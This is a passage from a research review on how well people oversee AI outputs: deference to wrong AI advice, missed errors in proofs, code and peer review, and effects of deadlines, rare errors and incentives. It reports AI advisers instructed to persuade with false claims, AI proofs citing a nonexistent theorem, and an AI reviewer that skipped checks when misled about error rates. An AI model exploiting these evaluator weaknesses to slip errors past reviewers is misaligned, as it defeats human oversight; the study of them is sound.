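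In another experiment with 450 people, half received a small bonus and learned immediately whether each response was right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* reports that this raised how often people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%. Since the bonus and the feedback came together, the experiment cannot show which of them helped.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested feedback separately. In the most informative of their four experiments, 420 students answered reasoning questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then received advice from an AI on five of them. On the first four, the AI was either always right or always wrong. On the fifth, it always argued against an answer that the student had got right, with an average confidence of 95%. Some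 students got only a one-line hint, while others discussed each question with the AI. Among those who had conversations, the following shares gave up their right answer:

| | AI right on the first four | AI wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

When students learned the correct answers, a good record made the AI's next error far more persuasive. Their trust was reasonable, because the first four questions included two on which they had been confidently wrong, and they had just seen the AI correct them. When they did not learn the correct answers, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded nearly half of them. Its record made no reliable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could be chance.

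Even without feedback, people could sometimes tell that an argument was wrong. In two earlier experiments, the first conversation took place before the AI had a track record and was about a question whose answer students felt very sure of. The AI persuaded 84% of the students it disagreed with when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On questions where students felt least sure, it was as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right. This fits the idea that people need some knowledge of a subject to notice an error. However, the AI in these experiments had instructions to persuade and to use false claims where necessary, so ordinary model errors may be easier or harder to notice.

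Researchers can also design an experiment in which deferring to the model usually leads to a wrong answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and used a model that almost always got these questions wrong. Participants could decline to answer, and in one of the five experiments, access to the model's advice reduced the share of "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%. In another, it reduced the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30% to 76%.

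Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people could not have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But participants did not know that, and what they could reasonably conclude depended on their experience with AI on other subjects. The experiment shows how harmful deference becomes when a model's general reputation is wrong for a particular question, but not that participants reasoned badly from what they knew.

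How much people rely on an answer depends on its content as well as the model's record. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and Liao, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which adding an explanation made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. The effect of inconsistencies fits the conversations in which Recchia and colleagues' participants overcame a wrong answer.

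### Deference as a baseline

Deferring to a better-informed model is quick and often gives the most right answers. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, which found that when the AI was better than the person, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. An evaluator who rejects 10% of a model's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones has some ability to spot errors, but still lowers the accuracy of a model that is right 75% of the time to 72.5%.

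However, approval from someone who always defers to the model does not show whether an answer is correct. Such a person approves all of 1,000 outputs whether 50 or 200 are wrong, so their judgments cannot show which of two models is better, or that a model has become worse. They know how reliable the model is only because someone else has checked its work. If it is reliable in medicine but not in contract law, and nobody has checked its work in contract law, they will approve its legal errors with the same confidence. Adding evaluators who also defer does not help, because they all approve the same errors.

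Any method for helping people oversee a model should therefore do better than deferring to the model. Recchia and colleagues propose testing methods against open consultancy, in which the model chooses an answer and argues for it, and the evaluator then decides. Many experiments instead compare a method with an adviser assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Deferring to that adviser yields only 50% accuracy, which is much easier to beat than the 75% in these studies. When they published, Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which a method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant.

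Beating this baseline on overall accuracy would not show that people had caught the model's errors, since they might have added knowledge of their own, as Bowman and colleagues' participants probably did. Researchers also need to report results separately for the questions the model got right and wrong, and to use questions that people cannot answer unaided. They could make the baseline tougher by training the model to argue as convincingly as possible, whether or not its answer is right.

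Hiding the model's answer from evaluators may not prevent deference, because they can often guess the answer. Recchia and colleagues give the example of someone judging whether a powerful model is truthful when it claims to share human goals. The evaluator knows what the model claims and has seen it be right about many other things, but a good record on factual questions is little evidence about its goals.

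## Finding one error in code, proofs and long text

An evaluator who does not want to defer to a model has to check its work, and in a long proof or program one wrong step can be enough to spoil the whole. To reject it for the right reason, the evaluator has to find the faulty step among the sound ones, recognise that it is faulty, and decide that the fault matters. Suppose they look closely at the faulty step with probability 0.7, recognise the fault with probability 0.8 if they do, and treat it as serious with probability 0.9 if they recognise it. They then catch

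0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 50.4%

of the errors and miss about half, although they do fairly well at each part of the task. Help is worth most at the weakest point. Raising the chance of finding the step from 0.7 to 0.9 would bring the detection rate to 65%, while perfect judgment of what matters would bring it only to 56%.

Longer outputs also create more chances for false alarms, so the evaluator has to be less suspicious of each step to avoid rejecting too many correct outputs. Suppose someone judges every step separately with a sensitivity (d′) of 2, and is willing to reject 20% of correct outputs. If the output has one step, they catch 88% of errors. If it has 50 steps, they can object to only about 0.45% of sound steps, and at that threshold they object to a faulty step just 27% of the time. They still reject 41% of the flawed outputs, but in about a third of those cases they have objected only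 to sound steps. These figures are only illustrative, because real evaluators can go back and reconsider a suspicious step.

Checking only the final answer is much easier than checking every step, but it lets bad reasoning through. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs that AI models wrote for competition problems. On problems with a checkable final answer, the score of OpenAI's o3 fell by almost 30% when the proof also had to be correct, but the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 8%. Both models are now old.

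### Grading proofs

The 13 people who judged these proofs had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of their country's selection for it. Over four weeks, they each judged nearly 400 proofs on average. They marked proofs correct or incorrect, had the official solution when there was one, and could decline proofs they found too convoluted.

Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. If each judge is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

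0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*², which gives *p* = 5%.

That is an overall error rate, and most of the judges' mistakes were probably misses. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because one judge had overlooked an error, which clearer instructions could not have prevented. The judges found 57% of the proofs flawed. If that share is right and all their mistakes were misses, the same level of agreement implies a miss rate of about 9%.

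But agreement between judges shows only the mistakes they don't share. Suppose every judge overlooks the error in one flawed proof in ten. Two judges will agree on those proofs, so 90.4% agreement is then compatible with a miss rate of about 19%. After the first several hundred proofs, the judges also saw a list of possible problems that an AI model had drawn up, and they said it made them better at detecting errors.

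Graders disagree more about research-level mathematics. *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of proof problems, had several people independently grade the answers to 43 questions, giving 144 pairs of judgments. On a scale from 0 to 3, the two grades in a pair were identical 56.2% of the time and within one point of each other 89.6% of the time. Graders agreed on whether the end result was correct in 93.7% of cases, but on whether the solution contained incorrect logic in only 66.7%, when chance alone could produce agreement of about 50%. Experts who give the same verdict may therefore have found quite different errors.

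In some of the disagreements in *IMProofBench*, the model had cited a theorem that existed and applied, but the second grader didn't know it and wrongly rejected the solution. The benchmark's creators expect the main graders, who knew their own questions better, to make this mistake less often.

Grading coursework is easier, and graders seem to disagree with each other mainly because they overlook things. In *When LLMs Help – and Hurt – Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate assistants often disagreed because one of them had missed an error in the student's proof. When they disagreed with an AI grader, it was often because the AI had correctly identified the mistake but penalised it more heavily. On one part of a problem, the two groups of assistants agreed with each other 93% of the time and with the AI 33% of the time. Counting every disagreement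 with such a grader as a human miss would greatly overstate how many errors people overlook.

### Where the errors are in AI-written proofs

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems that its contributors have solved but whose solutions they have not published. The first batch, in February 2026, had no formal grading, and Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organisers found some of the AI solutions nearly impossible to check. For the second batch, they recruited 30 referees with expertise in the problems' fields. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the referees met for two days and judged 39 solutions of up to 12 pages. Two or three referees judged each solution without knowing which system had written it. The editors passed 17 solutions, 5 as essentially flawless and 12 with minor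 revisions, asked for major revisions to 3, and rejected 19.

A recurring complaint was that the solutions covered routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. One solution, to a problem about matroids, explained the easy material at length but covered the crucial step only in a vague paragraph about standard arguments. An evaluator who gives every page equal attention would mostly be checking correct material.

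Other errors could not be found by reading the text alone. One solution quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to a paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, but that paper contained no such theorem. Another solution cited a real result but claimed that it held everywhere, when it held only *almost* everywhere, meaning that there could be exceptions on a set of size zero. Those possible exceptions were the central difficulty of the problem, and Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error. To find it, a reader has to know the cited result or look it up, since the rest of the argument follows from the result as the solution states it.

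These are all errors that referees caught. If every referee overlooked the same flaw, the solution would be recorded as correct, so the project gives no miss rate. It also can't show that people miss gaps in hard steps more often than other errors, since that would require a list of the gaps nobody noticed. The data on olympiad proofs show that judges overlook errors, but the agreement figure doesn't separate omissions from wrong assumptions, or errors near the conclusion from errors far from it.

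In *QEDBENCH* (2026), human experts often accepted university-level proofs that left out steps in standard contour integrations, a technique for calculating integrals, while some AI graders marked such proofs down. An expert who knows that the missing step is true and routine has not missed an error by accepting the proof. Experts could miss an error if they accepted a proof whose missing step only looked routine, but the comparison does not show how often that happens.

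First Proof's scoring also accounts for the work of reading a wrong proof. In the third batch, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), incorrect solutions could receive negative scores, while a blank page or an acknowledged partial result received zero for correctness.

### Reviewing code

Running code can reveal some of its faults, but reviewers often decide without running it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines changes that AI agents made to speed up software. Project maintainers had accepted 30 of these changes into their code. When the researchers measured speed on the main task each change was meant to improve, 9 of the 30 produced no significant gain or made the program slower. Nearly half of them also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests didn't cover, though such changes aren't necessarily harmful.

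The maintainers knew their projects and had no time limit, but it is hard to tell from reading a change whether it makes a program faster. The tests submitted with the fixes were little help. Only one fix in nine included a performance test, and in most of the merged fixes the added tests also passed on the old code, so they could not show whether the fix worked.

The figure of 9 in 30 is the share of accepted changes that failed. The maintainers' miss rate also depends on how many useless changes they turned down. It would be 50% if they had turned down 9 other useless changes, and 10% if they had turned down 81. The sample is also small, so the 95% interval for the share of accepted changes that failed runs from about 17% to 48%.

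METR's comparison of maintainers with hidden tests also provides evidence on rejections. Four maintainers from three Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes mixed with 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each change, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes.

The other 32% would be false alarms if the projects' original decisions were the answer key, but the maintainers seem to have objected mostly to small things, since they rated the human changes as 90% of the way to being acceptable on average. They may have seen the same faults as the original reviewers and differed on whether they mattered. Unusually, the maintainers also could not run the projects' tests or automatic style checks.

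METR also showed the maintainers 31 changes that had failed the hidden tests, covering 27 issues, and concluded that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid change in only one issue. If the tests were right about that one, the maintainers missed a fault in 1 of 27 issues, or 3.7%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 18%. This is encouraging, but people who reject a third of good changes will also reject many bad ones for other reasons, such as style, without finding the bug.

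### Peer review

There is usually no list of the errors that peer reviewers should have found, because nobody has searched the papers completely. Searching them again after publication can provide a partial list. In *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), researchers used an AI checker to search papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations. They examined all 316 mistakes it reported in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263.

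The 60 papers had passed peer review, yet they contained an average of more than four confirmed mistakes each. They were not typical papers, because the researchers chose ones in which the checker had reported at least one potentially substantive mistake. Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor, but the researchers considered 86 substantive. One paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when the real figure was about 0.3 million. A reviewer could have noticed this only by knowing the dataset or looking it up.

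Calculating a miss rate for peer review would also require knowing how many mistakes reviewers caught, and authors had presumably corrected many of those before publication. Reviewers may have seen some of the remaining mistakes and thought them too small to mention. Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers. This would have made a good test of human reviewers, but they gave the copies only to the AI checker, so the 60% detection rate they report is the AI's.

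Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, split the reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals into individual criticisms. On average, one human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the points that another human reviewer of the same paper had raised.

If all faults were equally visible, and reviewers worked independently and reported everything they saw, one reviewer would detect 25.8% of faults, and three together would miss about 41% (0.742³). Real detection could be better, because reviewers have different specialities, don't write down everything they notice, and often suggest improvements instead of pointing out errors. It could also be worse, because the comparison leaves out faults that no reviewer noticed, and the faults two reviewers share are likely to be the most obvious ones.

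Reviewers' criticisms are not always right either. For the same study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms from people and AI systems, first for correctness, then for significance, and then for whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. Even the best-rated human reviewer of each paper scored only 48.2% on a composite of these criteria. The scientists averaged about ten minutes per criticism, although the reviewer had already told them where to look.

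In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two committees independently review about 10% of its submissions. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. But the committees also judged novelty and importance, so the result shows little about how well they found errors.

Reviewers can also fail to act on an error that someone else has pointed out. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) recounts how the *American Economic Review* rejected a paper by Hirano and Toda that raised a problem with earlier work. The economists whose work was criticized recommended rejection, and some of the three independent referees dismissed the problem as semantic. Judging by their reports, none of the three had read the proofs. This is a personal account of one dispute and doesn't include the referees' side.

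### When the evaluator and the key disagree

When an evaluator rejects an output that the answer key lists as correct, researchers can often tell which is wrong by asking the evaluator for the exact objection. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the referees of one First Proof solution constructed a counterexample to a claim that the proof relied on. In another solution, a referee showed that enlarging the shapes in the problem by a factor of *c* multiplied one side of an inequality by *c*⁴ and the other by *c*⁵, so the inequality could not hold at every size. Anyone who knows the relevant mathematics can check such objections.

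An evaluator's doubt about a step is weaker evidence of an error than a counterexample. One referee found a step unclear that turned out to follow immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks. Other objections fail because the evaluator doesn't know the field's conventions. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) discusses a First Proof problem in which specialists take it for granted that certain groups are linear, although this is not true in general. One AI proof relied on this convention and also contained a well-hidden fatal error elsewhere, so an evaluator could reject it for assuming linearity rather than for the actual error.

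Evaluators can often check a disputed claim about code by running the case in question. For example, a maintainer may claim that a change breaks another part of the program even though it passed SWE-bench's tests. Passing those tests doesn't rule this out, because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original fix modified (*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, 2025). Running the project's other tests, or writing a new one for the disputed input, provides better evidence.

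Sometimes both are right by their own standards. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) sets out two standards for judging proofs, one for olympiad solutions and one for expert-level solutions:

| Fault | Olympiad standard | Expert-level standard |
|---|---|---|
| Routine details are missing | Minor | Minor |
| A difficult argument is missing, but the proof gives a coherent route to it that nobody has shown to fail | Substantial | Minor |
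| The core of the proof relies on a false claim | Substantial | Substantial |

Someone who accepts a proof with a fault of the middle kind has missed an error under the olympiad standard but judged the proof correctly under the expert-level standard. Researchers therefore need to tell evaluators which standard the answer key follows before the evaluators start.

Referees who share a standard can still disagree about borderline cases. First Proof's organisers told referees to call a flaw minor only if they would trust a mathematician in the field to repair it without anyone checking the repair. The referees of one solution still debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions. It relied on an unproved claim that they thought was probably true, and they spent a long time working out how one might prove it. Their disagreement wouldn't affect a key that recorded only whether a solution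 passed, because both verdicts are failures.

Some researchers leave disputed cases out of the answer key. *RMA* (2026) had at least three experts judge each AI-written proof and recorded any verdict that was not unanimous as inconclusive. If three experts each independently miss the error in 30% of flawed proofs, all three will wrongly accept only 2.7% of those proofs. But all three will reject only 34%, and the other 63% will be inconclusive.

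*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) builds its test set from First Proof solutions. It discards one system whose proofs contained many errors, then keeps only the proofs on which the referees agreed. This leaves 16 proofs, 13 of them flawed, with 24 distinct errors identified, though the list may be incomplete. Excluding the proofs on which the referees disagreed probably makes the test easier.

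## Time, rare errors, fatigue and incentives

The referees of First Proof met for two days, and the software maintainers had no time limit. Many people who evaluate AI outputs work faster, are paid, and review long runs of mostly correct outputs. These conditions could make evaluators worse at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones, or less willing to reject any output. Few experiments report both misses (incorrect outputs accepted) and false alarms (correct outputs rejected), so it is often unclear which has happened.

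### Deadlines

A hurried evaluator has less time to find evidence against an answer, and can save time by agreeing with the AI. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested this with logic puzzles about prescribing medicines to sick aliens. The screen always showed all the information participants needed to check the AI's recommendation. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a less effective one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, about half of them with a countdown of 60 seconds per puzzle. When the countdown ran out, the numbers turned red and went negative, but nothing else happened.

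| | AI's advice shown first | AI's advice shown after the person's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Followed poor advice, no countdown | 41% | 36% |
| Followed poor advice, countdown | 59% | 44% |
| Time per puzzle, no countdown | 76 seconds | 79 seconds |
| Time per puzzle, countdown | 41 seconds | 55 seconds |

When the advice came first, the countdown significantly increased how often people followed poor advice. This rate is close to a miss rate, although "poor advice" includes medicines that worked but were not the best. The average score fell only from 0.77 to 0.74, so reporting accuracy alone would have hidden most of the change. Swaroop and colleagues did not report how often people rejected the best medicine, so the extra misses could have occurred because people checked less carefully or because they were more willing to agree.

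An earlier experiment by the same researchers found no significant effect when 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a countdown. Once they had worked under time pressure, they kept up much the same pace without the countdown. Experiments that compare people with themselves can therefore underestimate a deadline's effect. If professional evaluators behave the same way, relaxing a deadline may not immediately undo its effects.

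*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reports that time pressure lowered accuracy only slightly, but made people with a wrong first answer less likely to switch to correct advice and people with a right first answer less likely to resist wrong advice. This suggests that people became worse at telling good advice from bad. If they had only become more willing to agree with the AI, they would also have accepted more correct advice.

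Deadlines can also make errors larger without making them more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology professionals estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They had a 10-second countdown for half of the images. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, a level that matters for DNA sequencing. Participants who had been correct alone became wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate in 19 of 280 judgments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it.

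That is about 7% of judgments in each condition. People must have given in to wrong advice at a higher rate than this, because the 280 judgments include those where the AI was right. Nineteen cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect of the countdown. But in these cases, the average estimate was off by 28 percentage points with the countdown and by 19 without it. Participants also moved closer to the AI's estimates overall when they were short of time.

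### Rare errors

People searching for something are more likely to overlook it when it is rare. Wolfe and colleagues described this prevalence effect in visual search in 2005, and it matters for tasks such as airport baggage screening. If it also applies to AI outputs, evaluators will miss a larger share of a model's errors as the model improves.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on how rarity affects errors, in which 96 students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. Three pathologists supplied the correct labels. Before each block of images, the researchers told the students what share of the cells were cancerous. When the share was 10%, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. As cancerous cells became more common, misses fell and false alarms rose,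 which suggests that the students became more willing to call a cell cancerous. If rarity had only made them worse at telling the cells apart, false alarms would not have fallen as misses rose.

Having students vote did not help at 10%. Larger groups missed cancerous cells more often, because the average student missed more than half of them.

A higher threshold is not necessarily a mistake. Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images in contests for prizes. One image in five was cancerous. In the conditions where the feedback images had the same share of cancerous cells, participants missed roughly 35 to 40% of them and raised false alarms on 10 to 15% of the healthy ones. The midpoints of these ranges give a sensitivity of

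d′ = z(0.625) − z(0.125) = 0.32 − (−1.15) = 1.47.

A person with this sensitivity who wanted to be right as often as possible would put the threshold at

d′/2 + ln(0.8/0.2)/d′ = 1.68

standard deviations above the average healthy cell. That person would miss 58% of the cancerous cells and raise false alarms on 5% of the healthy ones. The participants therefore missed *fewer* cancerous cells than they would have if they had maximised their accuracy.

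The researchers' data support this calculation. Some participants gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. The researchers adjusted each person's probabilities to match how often cells were cancerous in images with known answers. After this correction, the individual miss rate rose to 58% and the false alarm rate fell to about 3%.

People evidently set their threshold for reporting a positive case partly by how often they have recently seen one. In the contests, participants were shown the correct answer after judging a third of the images, and those images determined the prizes. When half of these images, rather than a fifth, showed cancerous cells, participants missed fewer cancerous cells among the other images but raised more false alarms, even though the share of cancerous cells among those other images was the same.

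Groups did better when the researchers also corrected the group's average. When feedback was unbalanced, a group of nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Averaging nine adjusted probabilities and then further correcting the average reduced misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. The correction worked because the group's averages were consistently too low. For example, when the average was between 29% and 43%, roughly three quarters of the images were cancerous. To make this correction, an organisation needs some items with known answers.

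These experiments concern cells, not AI outputs. The closest evidence on AI advice comes from a study by Jones and colleagues. Students in that study gave up a right answer much more often after an AI had been right four times than after it had been wrong four times, provided they learned the correct answers. Four questions with an AI that is always right or always wrong poorly approximate months of using a model that errs on 2% of its outputs.

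Because of the prevalence effect, evaluators may miss fewer errors in a test where half of the outputs are wrong than they do at work, where errors are rarer. Researchers use such tests because realistic ones contain too few errors to measure the miss rate precisely. The sensitivity measured in the test still applies at work if only the evaluators' threshold for calling an output wrong changes, but it overstates their sensitivity at work if they also look less carefully when they expect few errors.

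### When checking pays

Looking less carefully can be sensible when errors are rare. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, considers the time lost when an error gets through. Suppose a check takes 3 minutes and always finds any error, while a missed error wastes 10 hours (600 minutes) of someone's time. Checking then saves time on average when more than 3/600 = 0.5% of outputs are wrong.

Most outputs could contain errors in more than one place. In Lijo's example, a financial brief has nine lines that each take 3 minutes to check. Checking all nine takes 27 minutes, which is better than checking none if more than 27/600 = 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

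An evaluator can also check part of the brief. Lijo tested a model's ability to find planted errors and found that it caught 32% of them when it could look up only one line. This is more than the 15% expected from a random choice, though it rests on just 25 flawed briefs. If we use that figure and ignore the time needed for corrections, the expected cost per brief in minutes, including errors that escape, is:

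| Share of briefs with an error | No check | One line | All nine lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.0 | 7.1 | 27 |
| 2% | 12.0 | 11.2 | 27 |
| 5% | 30.0 | 23.4 | 27 |
| 10% | 60.0 | 43.8 | 27 |

Of these three options, skipping the check is best when the error rate is below about 1.6%, checking one line is best from there to about 5.9%, and checking everything is best above that.

Lijo also has a more general model, in which the evaluator can keep searching for as long as they like. If an output contains an error, the chance of not having found it after *V* minutes is e^(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. Let *q* be the share of outputs with an error, *c* the cost of an escaped error and *R* the cost of repairing one that the evaluator finds. Another minute of searching is worth it until

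*q* × e^(−*V*/κ) = κ / (*c* − *R*).

The left side is the share of all outputs that contain an error the evaluator misses, and the right side does not depend on *q*. With κ = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600 minutes, 0.85% of outputs contain a missed error, whether the model is wrong 10% of the time or 2%. But the miss rate is 8.5% in the first case and 42% in the second. Below an error rate of 0.85%, checking is no longer worth the time, so the evaluator stops and misses every error. A more accurate model therefore saves this evaluator time, but it reduces the share of outputs with missed errors only if its error rate is below 0.85%.

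These calculations require knowing how often the model is wrong. Lijo tested what happens when a reviewer's estimate of that rate is wrong, using a Claude model as the reviewer instead of people. Its instructions gave the costs above, and the drafts it reviewed contained figures from company filings that Lijo could check exactly. When the instructions stated the true error rate, the reviewer nearly always checked either none or all of the nine lines, switching from none to all between error rates of 2% and 5%.

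In another part of the experiment, 30% of the drafts were wrong. When the instructions gave the true rate, no wrong figures got through. When they gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer looked up about seven fewer lines per draft, and a wrong figure got through in 9 of 40 briefs, or roughly three quarters of the flawed ones. The reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so all the misses came from checking too few lines. Adding a warning to treat the 3% figure as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer called the figure unverified and then checked nothing.

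We can learn little about people from a model that does the arithmetic in its instructions, because people may not know how much harm an error does or may not suffer it themselves. Lijo applies the same accounting to an experiment with human consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, on a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without GPT-4 took 38 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those who used it took 26 to 31 minutes on average, but only 60 to 71% got the right answer. By Lijo's calculation, the time saved was worth it only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have seen little reason to check its answers in an experiment where errors did their clients no harm.

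### Paying for accuracy

Tying evaluators' pay to their results could give them a reason to check. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* tested this by threatening people with a loss of money. The threatened participants took longer over their decisions but were less accurate and made worse use of the AI's advice, although the researchers had expected the pressure to help.

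Rewards have had mixed results. In Shaw and Nave's study, a small bonus combined with immediate feedback doubled how often participants rejected wrong advice. Recchia and colleagues offered a larger but very indirect bonus and found no detectable effect.

Paying evaluators for each error they catch could reduce misses without improving their judgment, because they could earn more just by rejecting more outputs. To discourage this, the employer would also have to charge them for false alarms. Evaluators could then use the ratio of the payment to the charge to decide how readily to reject outputs. That ratio should reflect how much each kind of mistake harms the people who use the outputs.

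### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An evaluator who answers the question before seeing the AI's answer can compare the two. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, answering first made little difference when there was no countdown. Under time pressure, people followed poor advice 44% of the time if they had answered first and 59% if they saw the advice at once. Answering first took 14 seconds longer per puzzle.

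The average score was only slightly higher, at 0.76 instead of 0.74. This could mean that people who had already committed to an answer also rejected more good advice, but the difference is too small to tell. An exploratory analysis suggests that the delay mainly helps people who tend to follow poor advice. Their score on hard puzzles rose from 55% to 70% when the advice came second, while the other participants scored about the same either way.

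*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes such a procedure for accountants, who would record a conclusion, the evidence for it and their confidence before seeing the language model's output. The paper leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance on the model or make accountants more likely to stick to their own first mistakes. The second outcome is plausible, since tournament chess players who received expert advice mostly stuck to their first idea even when the advice was good.

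Answering first is also practical only for short questions. A reviewer can solve a logic puzzle before looking at the AI's solution, but writing a whole program before reviewing the AI's version would remove most of the reason for using the AI.

### Choice blindness

Some people do not notice when someone swaps the option they chose for one they rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness and first demonstrated it with photographs of faces. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested for it in the kind of comparison used to train language models. Fifty people each chose the better of two AI replies in 20 pairs. Sometimes the next page asked them to explain their choice and usually showed only the reply they had chosen. For four pairs, it showed the rejected reply instead.

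Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). One person had picked a reply explaining that people call Lucifer the "morning star" because of the planet Venus. The next page instead showed a reply claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

The experiment measured only whether people noticed the swap. It had no answer key for which reply was better, so the 91% is not a miss rate. The figure probably also overstates how many people were unaware of the swap. In 69 of the 200 explanations, participants gave reasons that fitted the reply they had actually chosen, and some participants who hadn't objected at the time described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Many of the choices may also have been close, and a weak preference is easy to forget. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing preferences only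 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

The page also showed only one reply, whereas professional labelling platforms often keep both visible. The result is most useful as a warning against relying on written reasons. In 42 cases, people justified their choice with features found only in the reply they had rejected, so a plausible explanation written afterwards is poor evidence that an evaluator checked anything before deciding.

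### Fatigue and the state of the evaluator

Evaluators may become less careful over a long session, or more practised. Comparing their first and last judgments cannot separate these effects, and the later items may also be harder. A better experiment would show the same outputs to different people in different random orders, and record misses and false alarms separately.

The evidence on AI outputs falls well short of this. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who followed poor advice more than others in the first ten minutes also tended to do so in the last ten. The differences between people were therefore fairly stable, but this doesn't show whether the average changed, and 20 minutes is too short to infer much about a working day. Professional Go players make more errors late in a game, but by then they are also short of time and face different positions.

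*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) discusses strain that lasts longer than a session. It suggests that stressful or distressing work may change which replies raters prefer, and that the preferences of raters working under the same conditions may shift in the same direction. That would be a systematic error, so collecting more judgments under the same conditions would not remove it.

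Their paper contains a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no new human data. They note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators and people who label harmful material, with much less about people who rank AI replies. The idea would also be difficult to test on existing preference datasets, which often record when a rater made a judgment but seldom how long the rater had been working, what they had seen before or when they last took a break.

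### Air quality and remote work

The economist Steffen Künn and colleagues have used chess tournaments to study how people's surroundings affect their play. They counted a move as an error when a chess engine rated it clearly worse than the engine's own choice. In one study, players made more errors when the air in the tournament room contained more fine particles. In another, professionals played worse in online tournaments than in person, although the difference shrank over time.

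Players could not choose the air in the room, so weaker players or harder games are less likely to explain the first result. The second result comes from comparing tournaments before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, when other things besides the location had also changed. Both studies measured how well people choose moves, so they give a reason to test whether surroundings affect people who evaluate AI outputs, but they don't show how large any effect would be.

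### Which effects apply to AI outputs

Only some of these conditions have been tested on people who use AI advice. The evidence is strongest for deadlines and the order of information, because Swaroop and colleagues randomly assigned people to these conditions and knew the correct answers. Experiments on incentives also used AI advice, but their results were mixed. These findings mostly concern short recommendations, and a deadline might do more harm when the evaluator has to find one wrong step in a long proof.

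The prevalence effect is well established for visual tasks and probably carries over to AI outputs, since evaluators have the same reason to accept more when errors are rare, but its size there is unknown. The case that fatigue, lasting strain and poor air affect evaluators is weaker, because it rests on other kinds of work or on a hypothesis. An experiment on rare errors would be the most useful next step, because better models will make errors rarer for every evaluator.

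## Whether critiques, debate and AI assistants reduce misses

AI can also help evaluators check outputs. One AI can list an output's faults or look up evidence, or two AIs can argue for opposite answers. Evaluators with this help should do better than they do alone, and better than they would by deferring to the assistant. Many studies only compare evaluators with and without help.

### Critiques of summaries and code

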